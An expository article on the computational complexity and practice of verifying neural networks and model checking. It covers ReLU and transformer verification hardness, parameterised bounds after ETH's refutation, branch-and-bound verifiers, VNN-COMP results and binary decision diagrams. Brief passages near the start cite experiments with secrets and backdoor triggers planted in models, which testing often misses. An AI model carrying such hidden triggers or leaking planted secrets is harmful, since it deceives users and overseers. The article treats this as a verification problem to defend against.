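Feng and Stiller also identify transformers that are easy to verify. Their early layers use only short stretches of text, and a single attention head then takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. The average is a fraction A/B, where A and B are sums over the positions in the prompt. A/B can exceed a threshold c exactly when A − cB can be positive. Since A − cB is also a sum over positions, an algorithm can find the prompt that maximizes it by working through the positions step by step. With two heads, clearing the denominators produces products of sums, and the problem is coNP-complete. It is also coNP-complete with two whole-prompt attention layers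 of one head each.

Experiments with secrets planted in models show how much testing can miss. In 30 cases, at least one of 4,096 prompts revealed the secret. Testing 256 of those prompts, chosen at random, would on average miss every leak in about 41 per cent of these cases.

The table gives the complexity of finding a violation or, in one row, of counting them.

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
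| Network with only linear neurons | P |
| ReLU network, exact or with a margin of error | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, exact | equivalent to Tarski's problem |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, with a margin of error | NP-complete |
| Backdoor trigger with finitely many pixel values | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Weights uncertain within continuous tolerances | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Exact number of unsafe inputs | #P-complete |
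| ReLU network already rounded to machine precision | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point network, precision given separately, bit-level specification | PSPACE-complete |
| ReLU network applied up to T times | NP-complete (T in unary), NEXP-complete (T in binary) |
| ReLU network applied any number of times, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Rounded graph network | PSPACE-complete, or NEXP-complete with a global readout |
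| Language model with limited prompt length | NP-complete, or NP^PP-complete with random word choice and a probability limit |
| Simplified transformer, text of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Softmax transformer, text of any length, unlimited precision | undecidable |

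## How close to exhaustive search must an exact verifier come?

If P and NP differ, no exact verifier (one that is both sound and complete) is fast on every ReLU network, but this does not determine how slow the best one must be. It might need about 2ⁿ steps for a network with n neurons, or only about 2^√n. For 2,500 neurons at a billion steps per second, 2^√n steps would take about two weeks, and 2ⁿ steps would take more than 10^700 years.

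### Counting linear regions

The simplest exact method tries every possible set of active neurons, but few of these sets can occur. In a single hidden layer of 50 neurons with two inputs, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane of inputs. Fifty lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, each with one set of active neurons, so at most 1,276 of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sets can occur. With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to nᵈ for n neurons.

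Within each of these pieces, every neuron in the second layer receives a linear function of the input, so it too switches along a hyperplane. The second layer therefore cuts each piece into at most about nᵈ smaller ones, and each later hidden layer does the same to the pieces before it. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and so at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions.

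Froese and colleagues use this count to bound the running time of a simple verifier that works through the network layer by layer. For each region found so far, it stores the inequalities that describe the region and the linear function the network computes there. At each new layer, it cuts every region along the new hyperplanes and uses linear programs to discard empty pieces. Finally, it solves one linear program for each region and each output constraint to check whether an allowed input in that region breaks the constraint. The total time is n^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the written-out network.

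Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each of which has 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons. The bound on the number of regions is of the order of 50³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁵⁰, far below the 2³⁰⁰ possible lists of active neurons. A more careful count lowers the bound further. Fifty hyperplanes cut five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, and the sixth power of that number is about 2 × 10³⁸. If a network had that many regions, a computer that handled a billion per second would still need more than 10²¹ years. The real number may be far smaller, and practical verifiers avoid listing all the regions.

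Counting regions helps only when there are few inputs. If a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, all 2ⁿ lists for that layer can occur. Even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image gives a network 784 inputs, so the method suits controllers that read a few sensors much better than it suits image classifiers.

### Getting the number of inputs out of the exponent

Even with few inputs, the bound n^((ℓ−1)d) grows quickly with the number of neurons n, because the number of inputs d is in the exponent. With one hidden layer and 10 inputs, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by 1,024. If a verifier took 2ᵈ·n³ steps instead, doubling the neurons would multiply the time by 8, whatever the number of inputs.

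A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* with respect to a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·Nᶜ, where N is the input size, c is a constant and f can be any function of k, however fast it grows. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates this with the Vertex Cover problem. Suppose a town wants to post k guards at crossroads so that every street has a guard at one end or both. Any unguarded street needs a guard at one of its two ends, so an algorithm can try each end, then repeat with another unguarded street. Placing k guards this way takes at most 2ᵏ cases. With 10 guards and 1,000 crossroads, that is 1,024 cases, compared with about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten crossroads.

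Nobody knows a similar shortcut for Clique, the earlier problem of finding k mutual friends. Fast matrix multiplication reduces the time from about nᵏ to about n^(0.75k) when k is divisible by 3, according to figures in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), but k stays in the exponent.

Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output takes (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial, so the exponential part of the running time depends only on d. It was reasonable to hope for a similar algorithm for verification, but whether one exists was an open question until Froese and colleagues answered it.

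Their answer uses the W-hierarchy, which ranks problems that are probably not fixed-parameter tractable. In each problem, we choose k items so that a logical circuit accepts the choice. The problem's level is the largest number of large gates, those with three or more inputs, on any path through the circuit. For Clique, the circuit checks for each pair of strangers that they are not both in the group, and one large AND gate combines these small checks, so Clique is in W[1]. Now suppose a city wants to choose k sites for fire stations so that every district has one nearby. Each district needs a large OR gate over the sites near it, and a large AND gate combines the districts, so this problem is in W[2]. Most theorists believe that the problems get strictly harder at each level and that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. They write the second belief as FPT ≠ W[1], and it plays much the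 same role in this field as P ≠ NP does elsewhere.

### Finding a team with a small network

Froese and colleagues proved that, for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, verifying networks with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, d. If FPT ≠ W[1], no exact verifier runs in time f(d)·Nᶜ, even for networks with one hidden layer.

The reduction from 3-SAT could not show this, because it gives the network one input per variable, so the number of inputs grows with the formula. A reduction that transfers the hardness of Clique may give the network only about k inputs when the group has k members. The numerical value of each input therefore has to identify one person out of many.

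For example, suppose a company wants a team with one member from each of three departments, all of whom get along. Each department has two candidates, numbered 1 and 2 in the first, 4 and 8 in the second, and 13 and 21 in the third. The network has one input per department. Its output increases by 1 for each input that equals the number of a candidate in that department, and by 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of the numbers of two candidates who get along. These increases shrink to zero a short distance from the exact values, and three ReLU neurons are enough to produce each one.

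A compatible team gives an output of 3 + 3 = 6. If candidates 1 and 4 are compatible, and so are 4 and 13, but 1 and 13 are not, the input (1, 4, 13) gives only 5. Froese and colleagues show that if there is no compatible team, the output does not exceed 5 on any input. A verifier that decides whether the output can exceed 5 therefore decides whether a compatible team exists.

The unusual numbering ensures that each sum identifies only one pair. If the first two departments used the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a sum of 5 could mean candidates 1 and 4 or candidates 2 and 3. In the list 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, no two pairs have the same sum, and the list can continue without its numbers growing too fast.

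Additional layers can compute further AND and OR gates, so the hardness rises through the W-hierarchy with depth. Froese and colleagues prove that if depth is unlimited, deciding whether a network can produce a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input.

They also derived a more precise bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH implies that no algorithm solves Clique in time f(k)·n^o(k), where o(k) is any exponent that grows more slowly than k, the size of the clique. Since the network's number of inputs, d, is about k, no verifier could run in time f(d)·N^o(d). For a fixed number of layers, every exact verifier would then need time n^Ω(d), with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d. Listing all the regions would be optimal except for the constant factor in the exponent.

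### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH held that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for some constant c > 0, where n is now the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps. Anthropic published its own refutation, with a computer-checked proof, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

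If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, the new exponent is n times log log n / √log n. With base-2 logarithms, this factor is about 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It falls extremely slowly, but it tends to zero, so it eventually drops below any positive constant c.

The team problem shows why the bound on verifiers depended on ETH. We divide the m clauses of a 3-SAT formula into k groups and treat each group as a department. A department's candidates are the assignments to its variables that satisfy all of its clauses. Two candidates are compatible if they agree on every variable they share, so a compatible team is an assignment that satisfies the whole formula. Each department has at most about 2^(3m/k) candidates, so trying every team takes about 2^(3m) steps. An algorithm for the team problem whose exponent grew more slowly than k would reduce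 this to 2^o(m), and a known preprocessing method lets us assume that m is proportional to the number of variables n. Such an algorithm would have contradicted ETH, but now it would only give another subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT.

The NP-hardness and W-hardness results still hold, because their proofs do not use ETH. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so theorists have lost one argument for believing that FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has shown that FPT ≠ W[1] implies ETH. The n^Ω(d) bound was derived from ETH, so that derivation no longer supports it, but the bound may still be true. Fortnow makes this point about the consequences of ETH in general on the Computational Complexity blog.

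The refutation also does not provide a faster verifier. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm solves satisfiability for clauses of any fixed length but does not speed up NP problems in general. For example, the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Verification probably has the same obstacle, since a direct translation would need variables for the individual bits of the network's arithmetic. This is an inference from how such translations work, and a more efficient translation may exist.

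Even for 3-SAT, the speed-up is purely theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does more than exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every assignment if the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The version in the main text does so below 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every formula that a computer could store. Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) improves its constants, but the proven running time still beats older methods on general 3-SAT only above a crossover point of about 2^(10⁹) to 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

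### What could replace the hypothesis

Nobody knows how to prove the n^Ω(d) bound without some new assumption. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional lower bounds for general computation as far beyond current techniques.

The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] is too weak to show that an exact verifier must come close to exhaustive search. It implies that the exponent of N must grow with the number of inputs d, but the growth could be very slow. For example, it does not rule out a verifier that takes N^√d steps.

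Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. An algorithm that took 2^(L^0.99) steps would refute it. The algorithms that refuted ETH do not refute SH, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under SH with slightly smaller exponents.

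They do not discuss verification, but the team construction implies a bound. If we divide the m clauses into about m^0.1 groups, a verifier that took N^√d steps would solve 3-SAT in 2^O(m^0.95) steps, which contradicts SH. A verifier that took N^(d/log d) steps would solve it in 2^O(m/log m) steps, which is consistent with SH. The argument also fails if the verifier's running time includes a factor f(d) that grows too fast, such as 2^(2ᵈ). SH therefore restores much, but not all, of the old bound.

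The *k-by-k Clique Hypothesis*, which Szeider proposed four days after OpenAI's announcement, does better. Choosing one candidate from each of k departments with k candidates each gives kᵏ, or 2^(k log k), possible teams. The hypothesis is that no algorithm finds a compatible team in 2^o(k log k) steps. Molter reports Szeider's proof that the hypothesis rules out solving Clique in time f(k)·n^o(k). Froese and colleagues used ETH only to obtain that same limit on Clique, so the n^Ω(d) bound on verifiers also follows from Szeider's hypothesis. This last step is an inference, not a published theorem, but it is a short one because the reduction from teams to networks does not depend on ETH.

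The table shows which hypothetical running times each assumption rules out for networks with a fixed number of layers. The entries for SH and the k-by-k Clique Hypothesis include the inferences above.

| Running time of the verifier | FPT ≠ W[1] | SH | k-by-k Clique Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N³ | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| 2^(2ᵈ)·N³ | excluded | not known | excluded |
| N^√d | not known | excluded | excluded |
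| N^(d/log d) | not known | not known | excluded |
| N^(d/100) | not known | not known | not known |

It is uncertain how far the k-by-k Clique Hypothesis can be trusted. It assumes less than ETH, which implied it, and it has survived some early challenges. Brunner and colleagues say that a faster clique algorithm from November 2026 improves only the constant in the exponent. Molter notes that the new satisfiability methods are known to beat the hypothesised limit only when very few pairs of departments contain candidates who don't get along. But the hypothesis dates only from October 2026, whereas ETH had stood since 1999, and Szeider proposed it in order to keep the old bounds. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* recounts that several other well-known hypotheses about running times have also been refuted recently, including one about finding three numbers that sum to zero. Brunner and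 colleagues already list weaker assumptions to use if SH fails.

All these bounds describe how the running time grows as the number of inputs increases. The ACAS Xu networks always have five inputs. Even if the k-by-k Clique Hypothesis is true, there could be an exact verifier for networks with five inputs and six hidden layers whose running time grows only with the square of the network's size.

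## How large are the networks that can be verified today?

The best verifiers can prove some properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but they fail on more than a third of the test problems for vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Most of these verifiers use *branch and bound*, and none of them lists all the linear regions of a network. Branch and bound quickly computes a bound on the output. If the bound is too loose to show whether the property holds, the method splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each of those.

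### Bounding the output with straight lines

Bollig's network with three hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand. The property to prove is that the output stays below 11 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The true maximum is 10.853, but bounding each neuron separately gives an upper bound of 20.825, which is too high to prove the property.

The hidden neurons apply ReLU to these three sums:

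z₁ = 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂, which lies between 0 and 5.3

z₂ = −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂, which lies between −1 and 11.3

z₃ = 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂, which lies between −10.3 and 10.3

The first neuron is always active, so its output is simply z₁. The other two are undecided, because their sums can be positive or negative. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU(z) is flat up to 0 and then rises. The smallest convex set containing this graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its top edge gives an upper bound:

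ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the third neuron, this bound is 0.5z₃ + 5.15. For the second, it is about 0.919z₂ + 0.919. Putting both into the formula for the output gives

N(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.502x₁ + 0.420x₂ + 5.837

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is largest at (10, 10), where it equals 15.06. This is a much tighter bound than 20.825 because the lines are written in terms of the inputs. Raising x₂ increases z₂ but lowers z₃, and the two effects partly cancel.

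In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with a line above its graph if the neuron's coefficient is positive, or a line below it if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the verifier repeats the step until it reaches the inputs. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(z), so the verifier can use any α in that range for each neuron. α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, improves these slopes by gradient ascent. Nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

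### Splitting on a neuron

A bound of 15.06 does not prove that the output stays below 11, so the verifier has to split the problem. Suppose it splits on the third neuron, which is active when x₁ ≥ x₂ and inactive when x₁ ≤ x₂.

If the neuron is active, its output is exactly z₃, and only the second neuron still needs a line. The bound becomes 1.0011x₁ − 0.0791x₂ + 0.8417, which is at most 10.853. If the neuron is inactive, its output is 0, and the bound becomes 0.0020x₁ + 0.9200x₂ + 0.8417, which is at most 10.06. Both are below 11, so the proof is complete after one split.

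The choice of neuron matters a lot. Splitting on the second neuron instead would have lowered the overall bound only from 15.06 to 14.99.

On larger networks, the verifier discards every subproblem whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. It also searches for unsafe inputs, usually by following the gradient of the output, because finding one ends the verification. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear, so the procedure always finishes in principle, but the number of subproblems can be exponential in the number of neurons.

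A verifier can also split the range of an input, for example by checking x₁ from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 separately. This works well for networks with few inputs, but halving the range of one pixel value in an image with thousands changes very little. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, therefore splits on inputs for small networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

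### The convex barrier

The split would have been needed with any choice of lines. At (10, 10), z₃ is 0 and the third neuron outputs 0, but the top edge of its triangle allows 5.15. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the neuron's graph, so any method that replaces each neuron separately with a convex set must allow an output of 15.06 here.

Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. (A relaxation replaces an exact condition with a looser one that is easier to handle.) They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible bounds of this kind for networks trained on small images, but these bounds closed little of the gap between the robustness that faster verifiers could prove and the robustness that attacks had failed to disprove.

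Splitting helps much more on some networks than on others. SuperSimple, a simple tool in the 2026 competition, searches for unsafe inputs and then computes optimised bounds, but it never splits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that SuperSimple proved 54 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, while the best tools proved 139. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties and the winner proved 121, so some trained networks hardly need splitting.

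Another way to tighten the bounds is to consider several neurons together. In Bollig's network, the second and third neurons cannot both reach their maximum at once. In fact, for all allowed inputs,

ReLU(z₂)/11.3 + ReLU(z₃)/10.3 ≤ 1

Adding this constraint to the triangles lowers the bound from 15.06 to 11.08 without any split. α,β-CROWN adds such constraints, called cutting planes, during its search.

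With one hidden layer, enough such constraints would give the exact maximum, but there can be exponentially many of them. In deeper networks, a verifier that describes each layer by a convex set and passes only that set on to the next layer can fail to prove a true bound, even if it treats all the neurons in each layer jointly. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). The second layer computes ReLU(p + q), ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), and the output is the first of these minus the other two, which equals (p + q) − |p − q|. Both terms equal |x|, so the output is always 0. But a convex set that contains the possible values (1, 0) and (0, 1) of (p, q) must also contain (½, ½), which the first layer never produces and where the output would be 1. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 1.

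Treating both layers together would solve this example. But Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Martin Vechev proved that for any fixed number of layers treated jointly, the method fails on some deeper network. They also showed that multi-neuron relaxations become exact if one splits the input range suitably or adds a polynomial number of well-chosen neurons to the network. In this example, splitting at x = 0 is enough.

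### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the rules. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark add up to at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns 0. If two tools disagree, the one that reports the network as unsafe must supply an input that violates the property. The organisers then rescale the points so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

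Seven tools competed in 2025. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. It solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95 per cent. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 points, followed by PyRAT with 1,228.4 and CORA with 987.2.

Thirteen tools took part in the July 2026 competition in Lisbon. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400, and solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck came a close second with 2,278.6 points and lost none for wrong answers in the main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

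The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the easiest and hardest benchmarks, including a few that were outside the main track in 2025. Many benchmarks use a new random set of problems each year, so small differences between years mean little.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
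| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

When Katz and colleagues introduced the ACAS Xu networks as a test, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

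The competition also includes networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as the NP-hardness proof does. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 of these problems in both years. NP-hardness therefore does not make every encoded formula of this size hard to verify, though larger or less random formulas could still be hard.

The low percentages should be interpreted with care, because the designers of several benchmarks deliberately removed easy problems. For the vision transformers, they left out images on which a standard attack succeeded or a simple bound already proved robustness. For a benchmark of networks trained to be robust, the designer chose 18 of the 60 problems from the 5 per cent on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. The winner solved 63.3 per cent of the 60 problems.

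### Why the number of parameters misleads

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet its benchmark is much easier. One reason is that some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, although others allow all 150,528 pixel values to change slightly. If only a few pixels can change, most neurons probably cannot switch between active and inactive, so the verifier can treat them as linear. Verifiers also get more time on VGG16. Its 18 problems share six hours, an average of 20 minutes each, while each vision transformer problem has 100 seconds.

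The vision transformers are small, but each problem allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255. Their attention layers also multiply uncertain quantities and apply the exponential function, so the verifier has to bound functions more complicated than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers used only two or three layers and three attention heads to make it feasible.

The ReluSplitter benchmark provides more direct evidence that undecided neurons affect the difficulty of verification more than network size does. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that the verifier cannot immediately classify as active or inactive, which makes the network harder to verify. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved only 77.7 per cent of the benchmark's problems, though it solved all of a new set in 2026.

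The number of inputs also affects how large a network can be verified. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. In 2026, five tools solved every problem in this benchmark, including some that required a bound for all inputs in a square. This fits the earlier result that the number of linear regions grows much more slowly when a network has few inputs.

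### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In *certified training*, the training program computes bounds on the outputs for a small box around each training image and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds. The simplest version bounds each neuron separately, like the method that gave 20.825 for Bollig's network. These bounds are loose for most networks, but training can find weights that make them much tighter.

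Networks trained to be verifiable tend to be less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, one network classified 83.54 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.04 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. Ordinary training reaches well over 90 per cent accuracy on the same images, but without such guarantees.

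A low certified accuracy can be due to the network or the verifier, and it is not always clear which. A wider network, also trained for changes of up to 2/255, was more accurate, at 85.37 per cent, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28 per cent. The verifier timed out more than twice as often on this network as on the narrower one. If the wider network is in fact robust on most of the images the verifier failed to settle, it may be the better of the two.

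### Wrong answers and rounding

A verifier's code can contain errors that a benchmark may not reveal. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported all 200 vision transformer problems as safe, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark is poor at exposing unsound tools, because they removed nearly all the images with known unsafe inputs. ACT also lost points for ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

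SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers wrongly report unsafe networks as safe, by hiding unsafe inputs where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. Every network in its 2025 version was unsafe. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, but CORA wrongly reported 18 of the problems as safe, and NeuralSAT 12.

Rounding can make a verdict wrong even if the verifier's mathematics is right. Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

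This affected the 2025 scores. The main scoring gave CORA and NeuralSAT points for their wrong answers on SoundnessBench, while an alternative scoring that allowed an error of one millionth when checking unsafe inputs penalised them. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers run each proposed unsafe input in a fixed software setup. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, they give the tool full points but do not penalise tools that called the network safe, so both answers can earn points.

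Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that such errors matter in practice by finding images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had declared the network robust around them. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, and by allowing for the rounding in the network itself. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors, but do not say so for graphics processors. The competition's organisers would like verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

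### One image or every input

Most of the image benchmarks test *local robustness*, which concerns small changes to one image, so a proof for one image does not cover others. If each of 3,072 pixel values can range from 0 to 1, a box that allows each value to change by up to 1/255 fills only about one part in 10^6,468 of the input space. Nearly all of that space is meaningless noise, but there are still far too many realistic images to verify one by one.

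Global properties cover all inputs, or a large range of them. The ACAS Xu properties describe ranges of positions and speeds of two aircraft, which is possible because the networks have only five inputs. Another benchmark tests whether neural safety certificates for simple control systems are valid in every state. Those networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems. For image classifiers, it is hard even to write down a useful global property, as the earlier example of dog pictures suggests.

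No benchmark in the competition involves verifying a full language model. The closest is safeNLP, which uses sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate network with 4,000 parameters classifies them. The designers generate many rewordings of a sentence and draw a box around the resulting numbers. The verifier then checks whether the small network classifies everything in the box correctly. A proof therefore doesn't cover the language model itself, or rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

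Leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers that current verifiers often fail to verify. NeuralSAT's developers have started working on verifying GPT models. But even a proof that small changes to a prompt's internal representation leave the next word unchanged would be much weaker than a proof that no prompt makes the model reveal a secret.

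## Why does the number of states explode in model checking, and what holds it down?

A neural network is usually one part of a larger system. The system's state combines the states of all its parts, so each new part multiplies the number of possible states. *Model checking*, which Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis helped to develop in the early 1980s, verifies such systems by searching their states for violations.

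### A level crossing

Consider a level crossing, where a railway crosses a road. The section of track around it may be empty, have a train approaching the road, or have a train on the road. The gate is open, moving or closed, and a signal for the train is red or green. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. (The model leaves out the train's position and speed, which are real numbers.)

A train drives onto the road only when the signal is green. The signal turns green only when the gate is closed, and it turns red again by the time the train leaves. The gate starts to open only when the section is empty and the signal is red. The specification is that the gate is closed whenever a train is on the road.

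A model checker starts from an empty section with an open gate and a red signal. It follows every possible step and lists the states it reaches until it finds no new ones. Here it reaches 10 states, which all meet the specification, so the crossing is safe. Four of the other eight combinations violate the specification, but no sequence of steps leads to them.

Forty such crossings on separate lines have 10⁴⁰ states in total, although 40 copies of the same few rules describe them. Because of this state-space explosion, a search that visited a billion states per second would take more than 10²³ years to visit them all.

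Separate lines pose no problem, because one can check each crossing on its own. When the parts interact, it may be hard to see that a large system consists of a few smaller ones. *Decomposition of transition systems into sets of synchronizing state machines* (2021) describes a method for finding the smaller systems. The method split one system with 8,932 states into eight state machines averaging five states each, or about 40 in total.

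### Two ways to measure the cost

For a simple safety property, model checking takes time proportional to the number of states and steps between them, because the search has to look at each only once. But engineers usually describe a system as a circuit or a program, and *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (Fearnley, Peled and Schewe, 2012) points out that the list of states can be exponentially longer than that description. Given such a description, deciding whether the system can reach a particular state is PSPACE-complete.

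A method that Walter Savitch published in 1970 shows why a polynomial amount of memory is enough. If a system with 10⁴⁰ states can get from state A to state B, it can do so in fewer than 2¹³³ steps. An algorithm can try every possible halfway state and check each half of the path in the same way. Halving the path repeatedly takes at most 133 levels, and the algorithm stores one 40-digit state per level, which comes to about 5,300 digits. But the search could take more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps.

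*Reachability in Cooperating Systems with Architectural Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (Majster-Cederbaum and Semmelrock, 2013) proves that the problem is also PSPACE-hard by building a Turing machine with a limited tape out of components. Each component stands for one cell of the tape and records the cell's symbol and, if the machine's head is there, the machine's internal state. For a machine with 20 internal states and 3 symbols, each component has at most 63 states, however long the tape is. Each step of the machine involves only two neighbouring cells, so the components form a line. The paper proves the same result for components arranged in a star, such as a server with many clients, so a simple pattern of connections does not by itself make a system easy to verify.

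Unlike an unsafe ReLU network, an unsafe system that runs step by step may have no short certificate, because its shortest path to a violation can be exponentially long. For example, 40 switches that count in binary take about a trillion steps to go from all off to all on. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some unsafe systems and some safe ones have no short certificate of any kind.

### Storing sets of states as diagrams

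A model checker can use a *binary decision diagram* (BDD) to represent a whole set of states at once instead of listing them one by one. A BDD is a flow chart of yes/no questions in which the questions always come in the same order and identical parts appear only once. The model checker starts with a diagram of the initial states and repeatedly adds all states that are one step away, until the set stops growing.

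With 40 crossings, there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, states in which every green signal has a closed gate, because each crossing can have a red signal with any of three gate positions or a green signal with a closed gate. The chart for this set needs only 80 questions if the question about each crossing's gate comes right after the one about its signal. If the questions about all 40 signals come first, the chart needs a separate branch for every combination of signals and grows to about 2 trillion questions.

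Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) used such diagrams in *Symbolic Model Checking* to verify systems with more than 10²⁰ states, at a time when methods that listed states could handle at most 10⁸. One example, a simple processor pipeline with four 12-bit registers, had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. The diagram of the pipeline's possible steps grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because few control and carry bits link each bit position to the next. Later refinements made it possible to verify systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states.

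These records reflect the regularity of the circuits more than their size. Burch and colleagues warn that the diagrams would quickly become unmanageable if the pipeline could also multiply, because the amount of information passing between bit positions would no longer be constant. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially whatever the order of the questions.

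### Skipping equivalent orders

If one train approaches each of 40 separate crossings, the trains can arrive in 40! (about 10⁴⁸) orders, and the system can pass through 2⁴⁰ states on the way. All these orders end in the same state. *Partial-order reduction* explores only one order, which passes through 41 states.

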